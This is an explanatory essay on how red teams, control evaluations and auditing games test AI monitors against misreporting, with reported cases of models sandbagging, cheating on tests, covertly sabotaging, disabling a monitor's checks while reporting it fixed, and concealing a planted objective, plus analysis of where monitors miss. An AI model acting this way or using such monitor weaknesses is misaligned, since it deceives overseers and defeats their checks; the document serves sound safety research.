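# Red teams and auditing games as tests of AI monitors against unfamiliar misreporting

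## Monitors, red teams and auditing games

In AI safety, a monitor is anything that checks an AI model for misbehaviour. It may be a second language model that reads the first one's transcripts, or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property such as lying. Developers want monitors to catch misreporting, among other things. Misreporting occurs when a model's answers, self-descriptions, logs or test performance misrepresent what it did, can do or believes. Developers tune monitors on known kinds of misreporting, and a monitor that does well on those may still miss unfamiliar kinds. Red teams test for this by playing the adversary and deliberately creating deceptive behaviour, which a defending blue team tries to detect. Researchers disagree about how far results on invented deception carry over to whatever a misaligned model,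 one whose aims differ from its developers', might devise by itself.

### One case, and two ways for a monitor to be wrong

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the published record of the model's tests, describes a small, clear case of misreporting. During internal testing, an earlier version of the model was working on an estimation question when it accidentally found the exact answer by a prohibited method. Instead of disclosing this, it tried to solve the question independently, and it noted in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting) that its final answer must not be too accurate. An answer made deliberately less accurate misrepresents both how the model worked and what it knew.

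This is close to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. A misaligned model could have reasons to sandbag on a larger scale, since a poor result might improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic raised this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

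The estimation case was easy to read because the model wrote down its plan, but models often don't. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When AISI staff asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. In many runs, the chain of thought didn't mention the cheating either.

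AISI relied on a monitor, a language model that read each run from start to finish and marked whether any step broke the rules. AISI's staff revised the monitor several times to lower its false alarm rate, the share of runs that followed the rules but were flagged anyway. They then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate its miss rate (also called the false negative rate), the share of runs that broke the rules but were not flagged.

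Many monitors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a transcript counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Balanced accuracy combines the two by averaging the share of deceptive cases caught and the share of honest cases cleared. A monitor that flags everything catches every deceptive case but clears no honest ones, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance.

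False alarms become a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. At one real case per million, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about a thousand transcripts for every real cover-up.

A monitor's miss rate depends on the examples used to measure it. Suppose, for illustration, that AISI's monitor missed one in ten of the known cheating examples and never raised a false alarm. GPT-5.4's 67 flagged runs would then imply about 74 real ones (67 divided by 0.9). If the model also cheated in a way that resembled none of the known examples, and the monitor missed every instance, the estimate would still be about 74. AISI presents its figures as lower bounds and warns that more capable models could find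 unforeseen ways to cheat.

### Why researchers invent cases

AISI could check its monitor against real cheating, because cheating is common and a person who reads the transcript can usually recognise it. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which is rarer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception from a trained reflex that happens to mislead. Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, as a poker player does by bluffing. A misleading reflex is more like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone testing a detector needs examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception.

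Evidence from real use is recent and thin. After an incident in its own cyber testing, AISI wrote in August 2026 that it had not previously seen risks around autonomy and deception show up so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In a document on the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging and no long-horizon strategic deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor with a high miss rate for strategic deception would have produced the same result.

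Timing is also a problem, because a developer who waits for confirmed examples before testing a monitor will usually get them from a model already in use. Anthropic's staff were already using earlier versions of Mythos Preview inside the company when they learned how far its rule-breaking could go, and they acknowledge that they did not know the level of risk when they decided to use them.

Red teams therefore create the deceptive cases themselves, before deployment and in whatever number the test requires. Because they built the cases, they know which ones are deceptive, or at least what they instructed or trained the model to do. It is harder to establish whether the model then deceives strategically or merely carries out a trained habit, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

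### Control evaluations and auditing games

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would work if the model were trying to get harmful behaviour past them. AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes it as a game between two teams. The blue team chooses the safeguards: a monitor, perhaps human approval for consequential actions, limits on what the model can access, and a way to shut the deployment down. The red team then makes a model act as an adversary by prompting or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). The red team's procedure for producing hidden harmful behaviour is called its attack policy. For a coding assistant, the attack policy might be an instruction to finish each task properly, insert one security flaw, and leave the flaw out of the summary.

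The teams run the attack policy on many tasks to get harmful transcripts, and they run the model without the attack on similar tasks to get harmless ones. The monitor scores both sets. The blue team sets the threshold according to how many false alarms its human reviewers can investigate, and the harmful transcripts that score below the threshold are the misses. A persistent red team will study what was caught, revise the attack policy and run it again. The result is a number, such as the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate or an estimate of how often harm would get through.

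That number measures a model's capability to subvert the safeguards rather than its propensity to do so, a distinction Redwood Research's *AI Control* makes. A control evaluation can therefore fail even with a well-meaning model, which would mean that the safeguards could not contain that model if it turned out to be less well-meaning than everyone thought.

Researchers often deliberately give red teams an advantage. To keep their estimates conservative, Ryd and colleagues gave the red team in their sandbagging study full knowledge of the blue team's training set-up and let it optimise against that set-up, The Decoder reported in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

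In an auditing game, auditors examine a trained model rather than transcripts. The red team first trains a model organism, which is a model given a deliberate fault so that researchers can study it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) sets out the usual structure. The red team gives the model, and in some versions a sample of its training data, to auditors who do not know how it was trained. The auditors have a limited time to question the model, search the data or examine the model's internal activity, and then they report what they think is wrong. The red team grades the report. In Anthropic's game, the red team had given the model a hidden objective of pleasing the system that scores answers during training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models underperformed on tests and others were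 decoys that did not, so the auditors could fail by flagging a decoy as well as by missing an underperforming model.

The auditors' job is more open-ended than the monitor's. In a control evaluation, the monitor is given the harmful transcript and only has to recognise it. An auditor must first find the behaviour among everything the model might do, and may never ask a question that reveals it. An auditing game measures whether particular people, with particular tools and a given number of hours, can work out what a model is hiding. Each game yields few data points because it covers a handful of models at most. *AuditBench* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier games that human games need available auditors, who cannot play the same game again once they learn the secret.

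Both tests have precedents. The term "red teaming" dates to the United States in the 1960s, and computer security firms later sold it as a service, attacking their clients' networks on request. The talk *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* connects this practice to AI control. A company that fears a human user hires people to play that user, but if it fears the AI, people have to make an AI play the adversary. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, introduced control evaluations in 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, in which weaker models that the researchers trusted monitored a stronger one that they did not.

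The auditing game is a few years older and began with image classifiers. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes how Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI played it. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to work out the change using interpretability tools (methods for examining a network's internal workings), without looking at the network's errors. Olah hoped that if people could reliably find planted faults, they could also find faults that nobody had planted. By 2021 researchers were proposing versions for language models, with a judge to score how much of the alteration the auditor had found. In Anthropic's 2025 game, four teams audited a single model.

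### Three grades of unfamiliarity

Olah's hope depends on what "unplanted" means, because a behaviour can be new to a monitor in quite different senses. Deceptive behaviours that work in the same way form a strategy family. In AISI's cyber tests, looking up the solution online and attacking the machine that runs the test belong to different families.

The mildest kind of novelty is a *new example* of a known strategy. For instance, the builders tuned their monitor on models that searched certain websites for solutions, and now a model searches a different one. The next grade is a *held-out family*, a group of strategies kept from those who build or tune the monitor so that it can serve as a test. If the builders worked only with online searches and attacks on the host machine, then blurring an answer to hide where it came from belongs to a held-out family. The most novel grade is the *unimagined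 strategy*, which nobody, including the red team, has thought of, so no one can give an example.

A red team can supply new examples by running an old attack policy on fresh tasks. It can also supply a held-out family if it develops one privately and withholds it until the blue team has finished the monitor. Where one family stops and the next begins is a matter of judgement, and treating similar attacks as separate families can make a test look harder than it was. If the monitor is itself a language model, its training data probably included a good deal about deception, so a family that the builders never used may not be new to the monitor.

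A red team cannot test a strategy that nobody has imagined, but it can keep the blue team from knowing which strategy it has chosen. The planted objective in Anthropic's auditing game was new to the auditors, so their position resembled that of people facing a strategy nobody had foreseen. Strategies invented by a red team are still only a substitute for unimagined ones, because someone has thought of them and red teams tend to have read the same papers as the people they are testing.

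A little arithmetic shows how much may rest on the substitution. Split all the deceptive cases a monitor will meet in real use into the three grades, in shares *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 1. The monitor's overall miss rate is then

*m* = *a* × *m*(new examples) + *b* × *m*(held-out families) + *c* × *m*(unimagined strategies).

Red-team tests can estimate the first two miss rates, but nobody can directly measure the third or the share *c*. In a hypothetical case, the monitor misses 5% of new examples and 30% of cases from held-out families, and the three shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The overall miss rate is then between 9.5% and 19.5%, depending on how the monitor does on the 10% of cases nobody imagined. If the shares were 30%, 20% and 50% instead, the same two test results would be compatible with an overall miss rate anywhere from 7.5% to 57.5%.

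To narrow that range, a developer needs a reason to believe either that the monitor will do about as well against strategies the red team didn't think of as against those it did, or that strategies the red team didn't think of will be rare. A legitimacy argument is an explicit reason of this kind, linking results on invented attacks to performance in real use.

Researchers who favour control evaluations believe that a skilled red team with full knowledge of the safeguards will attack them harder than the model could, so the red team's results err on the side of caution. Those who favour auditing games put more weight on having auditors practise finding secrets planted in a model without being told what they are. Anthropic compares this practice to the capture-the-flag contests of computer security and hopes it will one day support positive assurances about a model. Sceptics such as Smith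 and colleagues doubt that success on invented cases can support claims about strategic deception while researchers still lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception.

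## The case that a strong red team gives a cautious estimate

Supporters of control evaluations argue that nobody needs to imagine every strategy a model might use. Their reasoning, called the conservativeness argument, compares the model with a red team that knows how the monitor works, has weeks to study it and can retry as often as it likes. The model knows less, has less time, and will probably expose itself if an attempt fails. So if the red team can't get past the monitor, the model probably can't either, whatever it was planning to do.

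Testing a monitor against a strong red team is like load-testing a bridge. If the bridge holds a load heavier than any ordinary vehicle, the inspector doesn't need to predict which lorries will cross it.

Let *m*(*s*) be the monitor's miss rate against a strategy *s*, at a fixed false alarm rate. The red team tries a set of strategies and reports the highest miss rate it finds. The model may have other strategies available, and nobody can list them all. The red team's figure is a cautious estimate if, for every strategy *s* available to the model, the red team tried some strategy *r* with *m*(*r*) ≥ *m*(*s*). So *r* must be at least as hard to catch as *s*, but it doesn't have to resemble *s*.

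Developers now publicly rely on such tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all used control-style evaluations in system cards or safety reports published between September and November 2026 (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to carry out hidden sabotage and checked whether various monitors noticed. The model almost never evaded a monitor that could read the full record of its reasoning and actions when OpenAI gave little weight to false alarms. It sometimes evaded the production system, which OpenAI judged by whether the monitor raised the most urgent kind of alert.

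Results like these give a cautious estimate only if four conditions hold. The red team must be at least as capable as the model and know at least as much. Its strategies must include the model's or outdo them. And nothing artificial about its examples can make them easier to catch than real misreporting.

### Ability

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes the ability premise an explicit condition. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and a scheming model is one that covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. The paper argues that if the red team is less capable than the model at subverting safeguards, the red team's failure is not strong evidence that the model would fail.

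The paper also gives reasons to think that red teams were more capable than the models in 2024. A red team can learn from failed attempts, which a deployed model usually can't. It can also read the company's security protocols, use tools the model lacks, and get help from weaker AI systems that it trusts. But the paper offers no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than a given model, and it doesn't settle whether any red team could be once models are advanced enough.

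Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Getting past a monitor is a different but presumably related skill. In July 2026, AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* acknowledged that agents may soon outperform human experts at getting past monitors too. A misaligned agent might then get past a monitor that had stopped AISI's red team.

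One remedy is to put the model on the red team, so that the attackers are at least as able as the model. This works only if the model tries. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists as a separate assumption that developers have drawn out the model's full capabilities and prevented sandbagging. OpenAI's own tests cast doubt on that assumption. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform covertly, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged almost none of the cases, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. A misaligned model on the red team could deliberately attack the monitor poorly, making the monitor look stronger than it is.

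Effort matters as well as skill. Red-teamers who work for the developer, and perhaps own its shares, may be reluctant to find flaws that would delay a launch. The 2024 paper suggests tying their pay to the flaws they find, or bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. AISI tested successive versions of a monitor that Anthropic uses on its internal coding agents and found vulnerabilities in every one, which is some evidence that outsiders do try hard. This shows that AISI's team is good at finding weaknesses, but not that it is better at finding them than the next model will be.

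### Knowledge

The case for the knowledge premise is stronger, at least for now. In findings published in March 2026, after a three-week exercise at Anthropic, a researcher from the non-profit evaluator METR concluded that models could exploit many weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring if they had the right facts, but that they usually lacked those facts. Much of the researcher's confidence in the system therefore depended on the facts staying obscure. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had patched those that affected production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes.

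So an embedded red team can know much more than the model, but this advantage can shrink without anyone noticing. Agents that work on a company's infrastructure may come across the code that monitors them, and developers may train a later model on that code. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends keeping the details of safeguards secret and stopping copies of a model from pooling what they learn. A developer who follows this advice also has to check periodically that the details are still secret.

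The model may also have information that the red team lacks. AISI points out that developers often use one copy of a model to monitor another. A model might predict better than any human what its own copy would let pass. Whether current models have this advantage has to be tested, and briefing the red team on the company's systems won't settle it.

### The range of strategies

A load test works because all vehicles can be ranked by weight, but deceptive strategies can't be ranked on a single scale. A monitor might catch an elaborate cover-up and miss a much cruder deception that works differently, so a red team can't assume that a monitor that catches the first will also catch the second.

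The developer wants to know how likely the monitor is to miss the first dangerous thing that this particular model does after deployment. Griffin and colleagues point out that nobody has examples of that beforehand. The red team's examples come instead from a model that was altered or given special instructions, acting in a test environment on a harmful task that somebody chose in advance. Real dangerous behaviour may not resemble any of those tasks.

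Unfamiliar misreporting may not involve an adversary at all. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that most of the flagged events in its data did not come from adversarial intent, and that many came from agents misinterpreting a task or being overeager to finish it. A careful adversary would be under-represented in these events because they include only behavior that was flagged. Still, they suggest that much of the behavior monitors encounter in practice is not a weaker version of the attacks red teams build.

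Defenders can reply that an agent that isn't hiding anything should be easier to catch than one that is, and usually that seems right. But a model can also mislead a monitor without planning to, as when Claude Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated and a monitor accepted that its actions were permitted. A red team that imagines only a determined attacker could leave out misleading behaviour that is unintended and harder to catch.

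### Artificial traces

A red team that prompts a model to misbehave usually deletes the prompt from the record before the monitor reads it, but the prompt can still leave traces. Griffin and colleagues found that models tend to repeat the wording of their instructions, so the monitor reads a transcript in which an agent discusses a task that nobody seems to have given it. Monitors often quote this wording when they explain why they flagged the transcript. In such cases the monitor is partly detecting traces of the prompt, so its measured miss rate will be lower than the rate for a model that came up with the same behaviour unprompted.

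Griffin and colleagues also found cases in which a trace of the instruction led the monitor to excuse what it saw, which raises the miss rate. Because the traces don't all work in the same direction, they are harder to correct for. Red-teamers can remove a particular giveaway phrase, but it's much harder to remove everything that an instruction does to the way a model writes. The researchers don't claim to know how large the overall effect is, or even its direction. This damages the argument that a strong red team gives a cautious estimate, because that argument depends on knowing the direction.

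### Legitimacy arguments and a dilemma

Griffin and colleagues also varied the attack policy while keeping the monitor (one that OpenAI had previously used in production), the deployment scenario and the tasks the same. The miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%.

The exact figures shouldn't be applied to other systems, because they come from one monitor watching an agent less capable than itself. In most frontier deployments, the agent is at least as capable as its monitor. The argument that Griffin and colleagues base on the result depends only on the spread of the figures.

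A developer who finds a spread like this one and wants to say that the monitor is good must explain why the attack policies with low miss rates are a better guide to the real model than those with high ones. If the developer finds only low miss rates, somebody has to argue that a stronger or different attack policy wouldn't have produced a high one, which is hard to do. Griffin and colleagues made little progress for several weeks before they found three separate ways past the monitor. Had they stopped earlier, they might have concluded that the monitor was robust.

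Either way, evaluators need a legitimacy argument to connect the number to real use. Griffin and colleagues say that evaluators rarely state theirs explicitly, and that conservativeness is a common one. They think the conservativeness argument faces a dilemma.

If the test is very harsh, the monitor may well fail it, and the developer can then discount the result by saying that no real model would have had so many retries or so much inside information. A milder test is harder to dismiss, but if the monitor passes, the developer can't easily show that the test was harsh enough to give a cautious estimate, because traces can shift the result in either direction and some sources of error become apparent only afterwards. A developer could therefore accept a pass as reassuring but dismiss a failure, in which case the test was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

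OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra shows how naturally a developer can discount a bad result. OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes evade its monitors and said it took the trend seriously. It also noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade them. OpenAI said it was confident in deploying the model because its alignment evaluations found the model more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. A control evaluation is attractive because it should hold even if the developer is wrong about the model's inclinations. Those inclinations matter, but a developer who relies on them when the monitor does badly has switched to a different safety argument, which needs its own support.

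### What the defenders can say

Disputes about whether an attack is realistic are best settled before anyone knows the test result. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes a process for this. The red team names a safety property that it expects a model could violate, along with an attack and a set of evaluations to test it. The blue team can object that the attack is unfair. A judge then rules on whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the evaluations would reveal it, and whether the attack is fair. The red team runs the test only after these rulings. If the safeguards fail, the blue team has to change them, and another round begins.

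A developer who accepts the ruling can't reasonably call the attack unrealistic after it succeeds. This deals with the first half of the dilemma, provided the judge is independent and the developer is bound by the outcome.

For the second half of the case, defenders can point to advantages that the red team had and the model won't, the clearest of which is retries. AISI has started to automate part of its search for attacks, and the automated search repeatedly uses feedback from the monitor, which a deployed agent couldn't do. A monitor that holds up against this has survived a far longer search than the model could run in secret. This margin doesn't depend on guessing the model's aims, and it seems to me the most persuasive part of the case that the estimate is cautious.

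AISI nevertheless lists the realism of simulated attackers as an unsolved problem. It doesn't yet know how closely a red team's powers should match those of real agents, or how to use the weaknesses a red team finds to estimate how likely a given agent is to evade the monitor. A judge would need at least a working answer to the first question to rule on fairness.

The judge's process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. In the 2024 paper, the red team can return with new proposals after deployment, and the judge can pause the system if they are serious enough. But when the red team runs out of ideas, the strategies it hasn't imagined are still untested. A longer search within known families of strategies raises confidence about those families much more than about any others.

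### Five attempts

Defenders also argue that a monitor doesn't need to catch everything. A model may have to act several times to do serious harm, and one confirmed catch can be enough for the developer to investigate the model or shut it down. On this view, even a mediocre monitor should do well over time.

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of attempts and its misses are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chance of missing another. If a model makes five attempts, the chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

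Now suppose that the monitor always misses one strategy in five and always catches the other four. Its average miss rate is still 20%. But if the model picks a strategy at random and keeps to it, there is a 20% chance that the monitor misses all five attempts, and the chance would be the same for fifty. For five attempts, that is more than 600 times the risk if misses were independent.

There are cases in between. In general, if the model picks strategy *s* with probability *p*(*s*) and makes *n* attempts, the chance that they all go unseen is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *m*(*s*)^*n* over all the strategies. For a given average miss rate, that sum is smallest when the monitor is equally good against every strategy, so the independent calculation is the most favourable case. Here are three monitors with the same average:

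| How the misses are spread | One attempt unseen | All of five unseen | All of ten unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts, whatever the strategy | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 40% of attempts for half the strategies, none for the rest | 20% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Every attempt for one strategy in five, none for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This is why the novelty of a strategy can matter more than the average miss rate. A monitor that always misses one strategy in twenty and catches everything else has an average miss rate of only 5%, yet it is about 150 times more likely to miss all five attempts than the monitor that misses 20% of everything. Adjusting the threshold may not help much, because if transcripts of the missed strategy score the same as innocent ones, the monitor can catch them only by flagging the innocent ones too.

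The example assumes that the model sticks to one strategy. If it chose at random each time, the five attempts would be independent and the figure would fall back to 0.03%. Sticking to one strategy seems more plausible for a model with settled habits, especially since all its copies have the same weights and may well approach a task in the same way. The figure could also be higher than 20%, because a model that could work out which strategy the monitor misses would choose that one, although it would have to do so without much trial and error.

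Real misses seem to cluster. In Griffin and colleagues' detailed results, two attack policies had similar overall miss rates, about 21% and 23%. But on one task, the monitor missed roughly three-quarters of the attempts under one policy and none under the other. The samples are small (18 and 30 transcripts), but a gap that wide would be unlikely if the monitor missed a fifth of all attempts at random.

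The same problem affects the common advice to add more layers of protection. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attempts would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. But if their builders tuned both on the same known strategies and both overlook the same unfamiliar one, the second monitor may add almost nothing against it.

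## The case for auditing games with planted behaviours

If two monitors share a blind spot, any test built from attacks their makers already know will probably miss it. But in an auditing game, the investigators don't know what the red team has planted. Supporters see these games as the best available way to practise auditing real models, and as a fair way to compare auditing tools.

Researchers who audit a real model can check whether each problem they find is genuine, but they can't tell how many they missed. The Anthropic researcher Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, points out that a planted behaviour helps here because its makers know it is there to be found. For example, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model. The agent found seven of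 the ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models. They also used it to examine Claude 4, but nobody could work out what fraction of that model's problems it had found.

Marks argues that most of the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis. For example, an auditor can fairly easily test whether a model sabotages the training of its successor, but only after suspecting that it might. A researcher who already knows the answer skips the hardest part and learns little about whether a real audit would have succeeded.

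Planted secrets also help researchers tell useful tools from those that only look useful. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks recalls a method for showing which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on. The results looked convincing until researchers ran it on an untrained network and got results that looked just as good. Marks therefore wants interpretability tools to beat simpler methods at a practical task, in a "fair fight". An auditing game can provide one if researchers give the tool to some auditors but not others and compare how often each group finds the secret.

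### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's March 2025 auditing game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Developers train chatbots partly by having a second AI, called a reward model, score their answers. The reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a chatbot could learn to exploit its errors instead of giving good answers.

The red team made up 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The team first trained the model on invented documents that described all 52 errors as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, holding out the other five. The finished model also exploited held-out errors.

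The only link between putting chocolate in an omelette, recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimal places is that the model had read that reward models like all of them. If it had learned just 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to show a 48th. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

At this stage the model readily admitted what it was doing. The red team trained it to stop admitting this, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. The model therefore conceals its behaviour partly because of its objective, but also because the red team directly trained it to. If an auditor asked why there was chocolate in the sushi, the model might now say that it added depth of flavour, which misrepresents the model's reason.

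### How three of the four teams found it

The red team worked behind a strict information barrier. It gave the model to four auditing teams, who knew that something was wrong with it but not what. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue. The teams had to explain what caused that behaviour and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

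The auditors tried many approaches. They talked to the model and listed its odd behaviours. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private note and let the model continue it. The model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three teams gave the correct answer. The key step was finding the small set of training documents about reward-model errors. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model about such errors.

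The fourth team had no access to the training data, and it failed. It could still question the model, which might have listed the errors if the team had known to ask. But without the documents, the team had to work out from odd recipes and similar quirks that reward models were involved. Anthropic warns that one small part of the training data may not explain a real model's faults so conveniently, so a real audit could look more like the fourth team's.

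The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until it found one that responded to the crucial documents.

The researchers found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, so this result is weak evidence that the autoencoder can extract knowledge the model doesn't reveal. The autoencoder did better than the search on a harder case, a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data with the recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward-model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers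 showed that the features helped cause the chocolate to appear. They could compare the two methods because they knew what the methods were supposed to find.

### Replaying the game

Four teams are too few to rank tools, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could start fresh each time. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers also varied the agent's tools and found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. But they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so the success rates may not be representative.

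The later *AuditBench* allows more comparisons, with 56 models, 14 planted behaviours and 13 sets of tools. In the comments on Marks's post, the researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether higher scores on such tests would mean progress, arguing that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agreed with the principle but thought this measure could become a good one.

Another commenter, Fabien Roger, expected most tools to succeed almost always or almost never on a given planted model, with large differences between models. If Roger is right, a tool's average score depends heavily on what the red team chose to plant, just as a monitor's average miss rate depends on the mix of attacks.

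### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic audits its new models before release and has cited these audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage its work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would notice a saboteur.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded the results, deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained new models on what was left. This produced three saboteurs. Two were trained on results from an instruction to sabotage subtly, and the third on results from an instruction to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because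 of the company's misconduct. The set also included two benign models.

Some of the sabotage involved misreporting. When an auditor asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model disabled the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation. It then reported that the service was fixed and that it had simplified the detector to save memory.

An automated agent first tested all five models with the settings of a real audit, using about 700 starting instructions and producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving a probability above 97% that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic and below 50% for each benign model.

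The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. For the other two, the agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Suppose 2,000 transcripts each score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour. If open sabotage raises 20 of those scores to 10, the average rises only to 2.08. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

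Treutlein and colleagues take their result to suggest that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They call the sabotage "overt" because they did not train the saboteurs to make it hard to detect or to evade the audit. Even the two trained on subtle sabotage sometimes acted openly, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

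A model would be much harder to catch if all its harmful acts looked like honest mistakes. Auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. A model might also recognise an audit and behave well until the audit ended.

The game was harder than a real audit in one respect. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less. One benign model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report, a behaviour nobody had planted. The auditor treated the report as a warning sign, but under the game's scoring it counted only as a distraction, because the correct answer for that model was "benign".

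### Games with two models

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) made the task of the auditors, the blue team, easier in one way by giving them pairs of similar models. One model in each pair had an undesirable behaviour, and the blue team had to identify that model and, ideally, the behaviour. The red team also offered hints. The game had six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

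| Round | Difference between the models | What the blue team achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One labels any picture with a small red triangle as a truck | Picked the right model 82% of the time without hints and 100% with one, but never reconstructed the triangle |
| 2 | One is easier to fool with slightly altered images | Picked the right model every time without hints |
| 3 | One has secret instructions to use private data about its user | Recovered the full instructions without hints |
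| 4 | One claims that incurable diseases can be cured | Spotted extra components in one model; a hint led to suspiciously happy stories about cancer patients, but not to the full behaviour |
| 5 | One promotes the detergent brand Tide | Found the promotion with a few hints |
| 6 | One has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Found the gap with very strong hints |

Hints mattered most in the last three rounds, when the blue team had full access to the language models' weights but little idea what to look for. Standard benchmarks gave weak signals at best, but ordinary conversation could be surprisingly effective once the team knew the general subject. The round 4 hint, to ask for a story about a person with cancer, was specific enough to give the team much of the hypothesis.

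The researchers intended their hints to imitate clues that users or auditors might find in practice, such as one odd answer. That is less reasonable for misreporting that no one has noticed, which generates no complaints, than for behaviour that has already caused one. In real audits, auditors also rarely know for certain that one of two models is faulty, though developers can often compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

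### What blinding achieves

Blinding the auditors protects against hindsight. After their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues tried further detection methods when everyone knew the answers, and they don't treat success under those conditions as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

An auditing game can also reveal false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor with no list of possible secrets read a model's answers and either described a hidden trait or concluded that there was none. In one test, where a prompt told the models not to deny having goals, only 8% of trials on an ordinary Llama model with no planted trait ended in the auditor concluding that there was none. It usually reported a vague goal of maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, it reached the right conclusion about the same model roughly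 half the time. The judge in the main experiments would have been much less likely to mistake a vague goal for the secret, because it knew the planted trait and only had to decide whether a model had confessed to it.

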